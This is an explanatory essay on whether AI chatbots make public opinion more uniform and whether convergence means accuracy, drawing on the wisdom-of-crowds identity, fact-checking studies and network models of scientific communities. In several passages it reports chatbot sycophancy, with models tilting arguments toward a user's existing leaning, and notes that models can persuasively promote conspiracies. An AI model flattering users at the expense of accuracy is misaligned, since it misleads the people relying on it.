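# Does AI make beliefs more alike, and does convergence tell us anything about truth?

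## What it means for beliefs to be alike and to be accurate

A language model is an AI system that a developer trains to predict text and then adjusts to answer users. A chatbot is a product that runs on one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. Several rivals reported hundreds of millions, so a large part of the public now takes its questions to the same few chatbots. People ask them about their health, money and legal troubles, and use them to check claims in the news.

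Early in 2026, commentators began to debate what this does to public opinion. The journalist Dylan Matthews predicted in *Pro-social media* that chatbots would bring people's "senses of reality closer together". The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), called language models "a technocratising force" because they return influence to experts. At the end of March, Burn-Murdoch reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that chatbots in a test nudged users towards "moderate and expert-aligned stances". James Rosen-Birch replied in UnHerd (2026) that the users in the test were simulated, and that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, counts against the whole idea.

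The phrase "expert-aligned" conflates whether people's beliefs become more alike with whether they become more accurate. If the experts are right, beliefs that move towards theirs become both. But beliefs can become more alike without becoming more accurate, as Matthews's own example of a unifying medium, American network television, shows. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Viewers came to share a picture of the world that Matthews describes as "an inherently limited and slanted consensus".

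*Belief convergence* is a decrease in how much a population's beliefs about a question differ. *Accuracy* is how close a belief is to the fact, regardless of who else holds it. *Crowd error* is the distance between the average of a group's beliefs and the true answer. *Independence* means that one source's mistakes do not make another's more likely.

Researchers can measure convergence and accuracy in the same experiment and get different numbers. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decision tasks, asked which way they were leaning, let some of them talk to a chatbot, and then recorded their choices. The chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations (a common unit of spread). On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12. The 0.22 figure measures choices rather than beliefs. It also compares the averages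 of two groups, which can move closer together while people within each group stay as scattered as before.

People's agreement with an AI is different from both their agreement with each other and the accuracy of their beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' rate of agreement with an AI rose by 16.7 percentage points on fact-checking tasks and 15.2 points on opinion tasks after they read its answer. Such a rise would make beliefs more alike without making them accurate if the AI told everyone the same falsehood, and might not make them more alike if it told each person something different.

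### How spread and error fit together

If the true value is 100 and five people guess 90, 110, 130, 150 and 170, their errors are −10, 10, 30, 50 and 70. Squaring the errors stops high and low misses from cancelling out and gives large misses more weight. The squares are 100, 100, 900, 2,500 and 4,900, and their average is 1,700.

The average guess is 130, so the crowd error is 30 and its square is 900. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, is 800. The three figures fit together exactly:

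**average squared individual error = squared crowd error + variance**

1,700 = 900 + 800

The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's mean plus the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences and a cross term, which averages to zero over the group because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The result is usually called the diversity prediction theorem, the name the social scientist Scott Page gave it. It does not require the guesses to be independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out.

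If the five people all move to their mean of 130, the variance falls to zero and the average squared individual error drops from 1,700 to 900, while the squared crowd error stays at 900. If they all move to the true value of 100, both errors fall to zero. If they all move to 140, the crowd's mean is further from the truth and its squared error rises from 900 to 1,600, yet the average squared individual error still falls, from 1,700 to 1,600. The average squared individual error rises only if they all settle on a value more than about 41 away from the truth, such as 150.

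The move to 140 improves accuracy on average because the two worst guessers improve a lot, but the people who began at 90, 110 and 130 all end up further from the truth. The identity also does not guarantee that the mean is closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, a limit that *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. The original mean of 130 beat only two of the five guesses.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the same identity to changes over time, so the change in individual error equals the change in squared crowd error plus the change in variance. They then reanalysed six earlier experiments in which people revised numerical estimates, most of them after seeing or discussing what others thought. Estimates grew more alike in 90 percent of 2,236 trials. People who revised their answers usually improved, and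 in most settings they did so even when the group's average got worse. The exception was a network in which a few central people had most of the influence, where revising helped no more often than chance when the group's average got worse. Millions of people consulting one chatbot resemble that network more than a group in which everyone has equal influence.

An earlier dispute concerned the same point. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 participants in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006, and paid them for good estimates. Each person answered each question five times. When participants could see the others' answers, their estimates became more similar and their confidence rose, but the crowd error did not fall significantly. The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that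 the individuals had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and said the identity made this expected, because if crowd error stays constant and variance falls, individual error has to fall too. They worried about what they called "collective tunnel vision", in which someone who consults the group afterwards might find confident, similar answers with the truth at the edge of their range.

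The identity can be rearranged so that squared crowd error equals average squared individual error minus variance. This doesn't prove that more disagreement makes a crowd wiser, because individual error rarely stays the same as variance grows, as *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues. If the five guesses are spread out to 50, 90, 130, 170 and 210, the variance quadruples to 3,200, but the average squared individual error rises to 4,100 and the squared crowd error is still 900.

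### Four combinations

Alike or unlike, accurate or inaccurate: all four pairings turn up in ordinary life, provided that "accurate" refers to the crowd's average.

| | Small crowd error | Large crowd error |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs alike** | Everyone on a street says that the bins go out on Tuesday, and they do. | Everyone at a bus stop has read the same old timetable and expects a 9:10 bus that now leaves at 9:25. |
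| **Beliefs unlike** | Visitors to a country fair make very different guesses at the weight of an ox, and the average comes close. | Passengers guess that the drive to the airport will take anything from 20 to 50 minutes. A closed bridge that none of them knows about makes it two hours. |

The ox example comes from a real contest that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, and it became the standard illustration of the "wisdom of crowds". *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that errors cancel in the average when they are independent and evenly spread around the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) write in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the usual statistical accounts assume both that people's errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average. The airport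 passengers don't meet the second condition, so averaging removes the scatter in their estimates but not their shared error about the bridge.

Individual accuracy is stricter than group accuracy. People whose guesses lie far apart cannot all be near the truth, so the bottom-left box of the table is empty if "accurate" means that each person is accurate. With a variance of 800, the average squared individual error is at least 800, however accurate the group's mean. Disagreement at the fair was useful to Galton, who collected the tickets and found the middle guess, but it did not help a visitor who went home believing that the ox weighed half as much as it did. Much of the argument over AI and opinion depends on whether one has Galton's position or the visitor's in mind.

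### Facts, values, style and ideas

The discussion so far has assumed that each question has a true answer. Answers to a question such as how heavily a state should tax inheritance have a spread, which can shrink, but there is no agreed fact from which to measure the crowd's error. Lorenz and colleagues chose factual questions for this reason, after noting that much earlier work on consensus had dealt with attitudes to abortion or nuclear power, or with taste in music. Political surveys tend to mix the two kinds of question. Burn-Murdoch's article covers both positions on a left–right scale and the claim that vaccines cause autism. Only the vaccine claim can be true or false, so moving towards the political centre does not in itself make people's beliefs more accurate.

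Style is also separate from belief. Two people can run opposite opinions through the same chatbot and get back essays in the same style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polish or rewrite a text, its core content survives but the variation between writers shrinks. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent.

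Variety is often the whole purpose of generating creative ideas. A newspaper report by 刘 (2026), *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought uniform?"), describes a study by the computer scientist Emily Wenger that gave 22 AI models and 102 people tests of divergent thinking. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but more alike as a group. That similarity is a real loss for a novelist or an advertising agency, but it doesn't show whether the models would agree on a fact such as the boiling point of water, or whether they should.

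Whether sameness in a language model's output is a fault depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that a model should give the same answer to a mathematics question each time, though the method may vary, and different plots when asked for a story. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that when someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should give the same facts about drug interactions every time but offer a wide range of treatments.

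Public discussion is less careful. The Chinese report discusses together Wenger's experiment, the similarity of scientific papers, and an experiment in which a writing assistant with a hidden slant shifted its users' opinions of social media. Only the last concerns what people think. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews language, perspective and reasoning together as homogenization, on the argument that people who write in the same way may come to think in the same way. That may well be right, but it is a causal claim, and counting similar sentences cannot establish it.

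### How a chatbot comes to give its answers

A developer starts with a *training archive*, the body of recorded text and images from which the model learns. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model takes any stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

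This procedure favours whatever is common in the archive. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that it underrepresents outliers, and that the centre it pulls towards is skewed towards some languages and cultures, because they supply far more of the archive's text than others do.

In *post-training*, the next stage, a developer shapes the model's answers with ratings, rules or automatic checks. Where people rate answers, the model learns to produce the kind that raters prefer. Dhingra notes that averaging over many people's preferences tends to yield one manner of answering for everybody. Automatic checks can instead test whether code runs or a sum is right, and reward the model for the correct result even if the archive is full of wrong ones.

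The developer then runs many copies of the same model, so when two people type the same question, the same set of numbers produces both answers. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, but when one answer is far more probable than the rest, this changes the wording more than the substance. A social media feed, by contrast, selects different material for each person from the start. Matthews describes language models as centralised systems that "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user gives them some context. Rival companies' models can also resemble one another because their training archives overlap.

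Web search makes a chatbot's answers less dependent on the text the model was trained on. The chatbot fetches pages and adds them to the model's input, so the reply can include yesterday's news and will depend on which pages the search returned. Readers may not see more variety as a result. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that people encounter a much narrower range of knowledge through chatbots than through a basic web search. This finding concerns what people see and doesn't establish how it affects their beliefs.

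The other source of difference is the user's own context, which includes earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, notes saved from previous conversations. Matthews suspects that answers diverge seriously only for a minority of users who have supplied a great deal of context. Much less is needed to tilt answers slightly. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people came to the chatbot already leaning one way on a decision, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their leaning than one that opposed it.

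## The case that AI brings opinion closer to expert knowledge

People who expect chatbots to improve public opinion accept that chatbots tailor their answers slightly to whoever is asking. They think chatbots still move people towards expert opinion overall, because the same few systems answer everybody and mostly give the views of specialists.

Matthews illustrates this view with an argument on the social media platform X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, the investor Paul Graham posted a comment on the killing that angered many of his admirers on the technology industry's political right. People in the replies asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, based on an image of the scene and eyewitness accounts. When another user asked whether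 the agent had been justified in using lethal force, Grok again answered no. Matthews writes that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give similar answers, perhaps with a few more caveats, and he attributes the similarity to their overlapping training data. In his view, even a model from Musk's company comments "like a basically reasonable, intelligent person".

### Converging and diverging media

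Matthews calls a communication technology *converging* if its spread makes people's views of the world more alike, and *diverging* if it makes them less alike, usually by giving people access to more varied accounts.

Matthews's classic example of divergence is the printing press. It spread Protestant ideas further than earlier heretics could have spread theirs, but he thinks, following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, that it had a deeper effect by giving readers enough books to compare and find the contradictions. Before print, scribes struggled to copy existing texts fast enough to preserve them, and a twelfth-century monk rarely saw two authoritative texts side by side. The modern example is social media, where one person's feed may flatly contradict a neighbour's.

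Matthews's main example of convergence is network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. There were only three national networks, and none gained much by standing out, so their programmes grew alike. He acknowledges that this was not good for accuracy. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation. The networks soon gave up the consensus they had held viewers to, and Matthews notes that Smith's remarks would have caused no trouble a few years later.

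Burn-Murdoch uses much the same scheme, and groups TikTok with the printing press as media that democratise and polarise. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, calls this "crude technological determinism". The early press was expensive and needed a team of craftsmen, and in England the Stationers' Company soon held a monopoly over it. Cheap pamphlets arrived in quantity only about a century later. Radio doesn't fit the scheme well either, because it carried many voices in America and very few in Britain. A reader commenting on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) pointed out that American radio served minority tastes because programmes cost little to make, while in Britain only the BBC could legally run a station until the 1970s.

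Matthews's account of television fits this objection better than it fits his own labels. Television converged while three companies sold to one mass audience. As he says himself, a market with dozens of channels rewards a broadcaster for being different. So whether chatbots will make beliefs more alike depends on the technology, but also on how many companies supply them and whether those companies gain by giving similar answers.

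### Williams on why chatbots favour experts

Dan Williams's essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on 3 March 2026, argues that chatbots bring public opinion closer to expert knowledge. Williams argues that social media took influence away from the editors and officials who used to decide what reached the public. Ideas they had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack science, then found a large audience. In his view, chatbots are a "technocratising" force that would reverse that shift. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for anyone to know at first hand, and wanted institutions that would assemble the facts and explain them to citizens.

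Unlike a bureau or newspaper, a chatbot can also answer one person's question and then address the doubts that the answer raises. Someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism can ask about one study after another, and the chatbot will keep replying. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, gives the more everyday example of a person who takes metformin for diabetes and losartan and amlodipine for blood pressure, and wants to know which of four cold remedies they can take. With a search engine, that person would have to look up the ingredients of each product and check them against two conditions and three prescriptions. Kotran sent the chatbot's answer to an emergency physician, who thought it reasonable as a step before a proper consultation.

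Williams thinks that tone matters too. Experts who try to educate the public can seem condescending, and people stop listening when they feel talked down to. A polite machine threatens their status less. A patient, courteous chatbot can promote falsehoods just as well, though. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent advantage for truth when they had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, but a plain instruction to be accurate made the false side much less persuasive. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether companies want their chatbots to be accurate.

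In passages that Roper quotes, Williams argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to avoid partisan or false answers. He says they hope to make huge profits from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and such answers would spoil that product and expose them to legal and reputational risk. Kotran adds that their most important customers are businesses, whose lawyers, bankers and consultants have no use for a tool that gets facts wrong.

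This is a good reason to expect accuracy where customers check the answers and lose money on mistakes, but a weaker one elsewhere. A law firm will notice an invented court case, but few clients would cancel a subscription over a slanted account of a local election. Roper, who thinks Williams's essay is excellent, also worries about ownership. If the public gets its evidence through a few companies, those companies can alter the evidence as well as report it. Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines without their permission.

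It is also unclear whether experts gain influence when their knowledge spreads this way. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects easier access to knowledge to strengthen laypeople in their dealings with experts, and citizens in their dealings with politicians. This is compatible with the view that AI brings opinion closer to expert knowledge. A patient who arrives at a clinic with a good question about a drug interaction, for example, has absorbed expert knowledge and depends a little less on the doctor. The term "technocratising" therefore describes where the content comes from better than who gains power.

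Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says he is persuaded most by his own long use of language models, compared with other sources. He grants that experts are sometimes wrong, that a narrower range of opinion could be dangerous, and that sycophancy and the tailoring of answers to each user introduce "genuine biases". But he argues that critics should compare chatbots with what people would otherwise consult, and he expects chatbots to provide "much more reliable, expert-aligned information than most of these real-world alternatives".

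Comparing chatbots with the sources people would otherwise use is right, and it makes the case considerably stronger. Few people with a medical worry at midnight can call a specialist, and a chatbot that is wrong fairly often may still be better than a video from a stranger selling supplements. A chatbot is probably also an improvement on a feed of rumours, but it may be worse than a carefully edited voter guide. Kotran accordingly limits the claim to people who turn to chatbots instead of scrolling through a feed.

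It is less clear how many people make that switch for political news. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Kotran found in 2026 that 42 percent of American adults use chatbots to search for information, but this covers everything from engine trouble to holidays. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) sets out the sceptical forecast that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

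### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Williams had offered an argument and his own experience. Later that month Burn-Murdoch tried to supply numbers from data he had already used to show that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post on social media.

Burn-Murdoch began with tens of thousands of Americans' answers to questions on policy and society. Hvylya reports that he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US academic survey. He then used language models to simulate users. Half had no political background, and the other half had personas built from the beliefs of real Americans, so that the chatbot could tell whom it was talking to. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with these users. He also used YouGov polling on which partisans prefer which chatbot to assign simulated users to chatbots.

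He estimated how far a conversation would move someone by taking a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's reply (20 percent).

Grok moved opinion towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but drew conservative hardliners back towards the middle. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all moved opinion towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which pushed most people slightly to the left and moderated those on the far left. Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots are "depolarising and technocratising". He also found that they almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged elections or of a link between vaccines and autism. These beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

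Replying in UnHerd, James Rosen-Birch challenges the 20 percent figure at the centre of this procedure. Burn-Murdoch had justified it by citing a persuasion study that the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities published in *Science*. That study measured what happened when real people talked to models instructed to persuade them. It doesn't support the assumption that any user will move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says in an ordinary conversation. Rosen-Birch adds that nobody has shown that one language model's response to another predicts how a person would respond.

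The weighting also settles part of the result in advance, as a small example shows. Take a scale from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, with one user at 1 and another at 9. If the chatbot's reply to both of them sits at 5, the new positions are:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2

The gap between the users falls from 8 to 6.4. If the chatbot flatters them instead, with replies at 2 and 8, the users end up at 1.2 and 8.8, and the gap still falls, to 7.6. If the replies match the users' views exactly, nothing changes. The gap widens only if the chatbot's replies are more extreme than the user's own view, which is impossible when the user is already at the end of the scale. Averaging also cannot represent someone who hears mild agreement and becomes more convinced.

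Rosen-Birch goes too far in charging that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy altogether. Burn-Murdoch reports that his result held after he allowed for it, and that hardliners still moved toward the center when the chatbot knew their politics. However, a short exchange with a simulated persona may not bring out as much flattery as a real user gets over months.

The blogger at From Arse to Elbow raised a different objection, about the survey. Burn-Murdoch's chart put a large part of the American public at the extreme left, which is hard to reconcile with American elections. After an exchange with him on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the questions had been chosen to bring out the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, a person can reach the end of the scale by giving their party's usual answer to every question, and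 "away from the extremes" would mean little more than disagreeing with one's party now and then.

The same blogger asked why users did not end up bunched in the middle if chatbots are such a moderating force. The likely reason is that the formula gives 80 percent of the weight to each user's starting view, which preserves most of the original spread.

The findings that hold up concern chatbots' replies, which were less extreme, on this scale, than the views of the hardliners they were answering, even when the chatbot had been given the user's politics. The replies also almost never endorsed well-known conspiracy theories, a result that does not depend on the weighting or the simulated change of mind. The simulation does not measure how much any person's opinion moved. Grok's replies leaned further right than its rivals', which complicates Matthews's claim that Grok does not have its owner's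 politics. It also means that people who choose a chatbot to suit their politics would be drawn towards two different centres.

### What happens when people ask a chatbot to check a claim

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2026) studied how people use chatbots to check facts on X. Users can tag a chatbot's account under a post and ask whether the post is accurate, and the chatbot replies publicly. The researchers collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, addressed to Grok and to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. According to a ZN Consulting blog post about the research, these requests made up 7.6 percent of all messages to the bots and came from ordinary users across the political spectrum.

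Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. People evidently associate the two with different political sides, much as they do newspapers.

The researchers then compared the bots' verdicts on a set of posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time.

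A fair benchmark for the bots is well below 100 percent agreement, because two fact-checkers disagree with each other about 36 percent of posts. If every post has one correct rating, at least one of them is wrong about each of those posts, so fact-checkers must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time on average. A bot that was always right would therefore match a fact-checker on at most 82 percent of posts on average. The bots fell 6 to 10 percentage points short of the agreement between fact-checkers, which is a real gap but smaller than "wrong nearly half the time" suggests.

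The two bots agreed less often than Matthews's example suggests. They gave the same rating to only a little over half of the posts that both had checked, and in roughly one case in seven, one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Matthews thought deep disagreement was unlikely on a matter as basic as what a picture shows. But people who tag a bot under a political post are often asking about something less basic, such as a disputed statistic or a story that broke an hour ago, and the bots disagree fairly often on those questions.

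Supporters of the two parties favour different bots, so they will sometimes get different answers. But Grok and Perplexity agreed with the fact-checkers at almost the same rate, so neither side seems to be getting much worse information than the other.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans judged claims and then saw a chatbot's fact-check. The participants' beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The experiment is better evidence for Williams than the simulation, because it used real people and measured accuracy. It also suggests a limit to his point about status, since a chatbot's verdict carries less authority with people who distrust the company behind it.

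In a larger test, without users, a team led by Matthew DeVerna of Stanford University asked 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that standard versions did poorly at reproducing PolitiFact's ratings. Versions that reason at length before answering did hardly any better, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were available online. When the team supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the average score more than tripled.

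PolitiFact's scale has six steps, and a model that rates a "half true" claim as "mostly true" is marked wrong, so the scores make the models look worse than a simple true-or-false test would. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. Even so, the tests with supplied summaries showed that the models could apply an expert judgement when given one, but could not be relied on to find it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Chatbots*, reports on an October talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects chatbots to grow more reliable as companies combine them with tools that search the web and retrieve documents. He thinks they could become a default source of facts within a decade, though not inevitably. If he is right, much will depend on which documents the tools retrieve.

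### Similar answers, expert answers and true answers

People who argue that chatbots unify opinion often conflate three claims: that chatbots' answers are similar, that the answers match what experts think, and that the answers are true. Similar answers can still differ from what experts think, and answers that match expert opinion can still be false.

Chatbots can give similar answers because they draw on the same inexpert source. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests that *The Washington Post* ran before the American elections of November 2026 to see how chatbots answered questions about the vote. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 75 percent of its answers, and ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in a second round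 of tests it began linking to the Ballot Brief often. One man controls the site, which he built with AI to influence what chatbots say. Voters who used different chatbots were therefore getting some of their information from the same man, whether or not it was accurate.

Being moderate is also different from agreeing with experts, although Burn-Murdoch pairs the two in the phrase "moderate and expert-aligned". From Arse to Elbow gives climate change as an example. For years, news programmes paired a scientist with a sceptic for balance, and a viewer who settled halfway between them ended up further from the scientific view.

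Experts can be wrong, as Williams concedes, and a chatbot that reproduces their view faithfully will reproduce the mistake. The study of Grok and Perplexity used professional fact-checkers as its standard, and the PolitiFact test used a single organisation's ratings, so both measured agreement with experts, which is not always the same as accuracy. The difference matters a great deal for a post about a shooting the night before, when checking which bot was right means waiting for the full video or the court record, but hardly at all for a claim such as the one about vaccines and autism, where the evidence is extensive and the specialists agree.

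## The case that uniform opinion weakens collective knowledge

Critics of uniform opinion worry that once most of the public and many experts consult the same few AI systems, fewer people will be able to discover expert mistakes that those systems repeat. They could be right even if everyone who asks a chatbot today gets a better answer than they would have found elsewhere, because their argument is about what a group can find out over time.

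### Mill's argument and its modern form

The classic version of the argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed silencing unpopular opinions because they may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. He thought even false opinions were useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma". He argued that people come to know a subject only by hearing what others of every opinion can say about it.

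Sourati and colleagues quote Mill in a 2026 opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They review other people's experiments to argue that groups solve problems and adapt better when their members reason differently, and that language models favour whatever is common in their training data. As more people write and think with the same models, this variety in reasoning shrinks, and groups become less able to notice what they have missed. Models later trained on those people's writing may reduce the variety further.

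Much of the evidence concerns style and ideas. In experiments that Sourati and colleagues review, people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, and the less experienced or less creative writers gained the most. But their ideas were more like one another's. College admission essays written entirely by language models also closely resembled one another. Other researchers gave questions from surveys of values and morals to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in 1,000 separate runs, with a setting meant to make its answers vary. Its answers still varied much less than people's did, and most resembled those of people in rich Western countries.

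None of these experiments measured whether a group became worse at correcting its mistakes. Sourati and colleagues cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page for the link between variety and problem-solving, and write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* disputes what that work proves. Sourati and colleagues also concede that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand each other.

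### How a group can abandon the better option

A model of scientists who share their results gives Mill's argument more precise support. In his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment they think is better. Only patients who receive the new treatment provide evidence about it.

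Suppose the new treatment is better. The researchers, A to D, initially give this a probability of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D try it. By bad luck, both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's starting probability of 0.66 equals odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. The two results reduce these odds to about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46.

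| Researcher | Starting probability | If everyone sees both results | If each sees only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone sees both results, all four probabilities fall below 0.5 and all four researchers use the old treatment. They then learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the researchers keep their results to themselves, D still favours the new treatment and tests it again. That test has a 60 percent chance of a favourable result, which would return D's probability to 0.66.

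Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. The circles settled on the better treatment more often at every size he tried, but took longer. In a circle, a run of unlucky results misleads only a few neighbours, so the rest keep testing. When only one researcher in a group of six was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparsely connected one to abandon it in the next round.

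Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe the real example philosophers usually give. In the early twentieth century, scientists debated whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study by Palmer convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until the work of Warren and Marshall in the 1980s. If fewer researchers had known of Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

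Experiments with people give mixed support. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built up inventions step by step. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to do so. But Wu and O'Connor also cite an experiment by Mason and Watts in which poorly connected groups generally did worse.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the simulated effect also depends on a narrow set of conditions. Zollman had set the old treatment's success rate at 0.5 and the new one's at 0.501, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage over the fully connected group was under two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525.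 Larger groups gained little from the circle even at 0.501. With 100 researchers, the circle found the better treatment in every run and the fully connected group found it in 99.12 percent of runs, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Keeping researchers apart therefore helps only when there are few of them, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that this is when researchers most need each other's data. They suggest other ways to stop a group from giving up on a theory too early, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops it or having some researchers keep testing the less popular option.

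The risk also depends on whether people's beliefs affect what evidence the group collects. Zollman notes that if his researchers had been passive observers, evidence about the new treatment might have kept arriving after they lost faith in it. Most people who ask a chatbot about a medicine are passive observers, because their opinions do not decide which trials take place, as those of doctors, scientists and funders do. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry about uniform opinion among the people who run and fund tests than among the public.

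### When everyone takes the same good advice

Zollman's researchers went wrong because of misleading results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a group can also do worse by sharing an adviser that is more accurate than the ones it replaces. They use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They found that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works normally, whereas the usual objection is that everyone fails together if the algorithm fails.

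In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. For every pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order, the ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor, a standard assumption called the Mallows model. If the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

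| Choice of adviser | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.19 | 6.19 |

If both firms begin with their own evaluators, Firm 1 gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm 2 then does better by switching too, and both end up slightly worse off than when they started. When both use the algorithm and it ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. A separate evaluator would give the candidate another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4 percent of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6 percent when they use separate evaluators.

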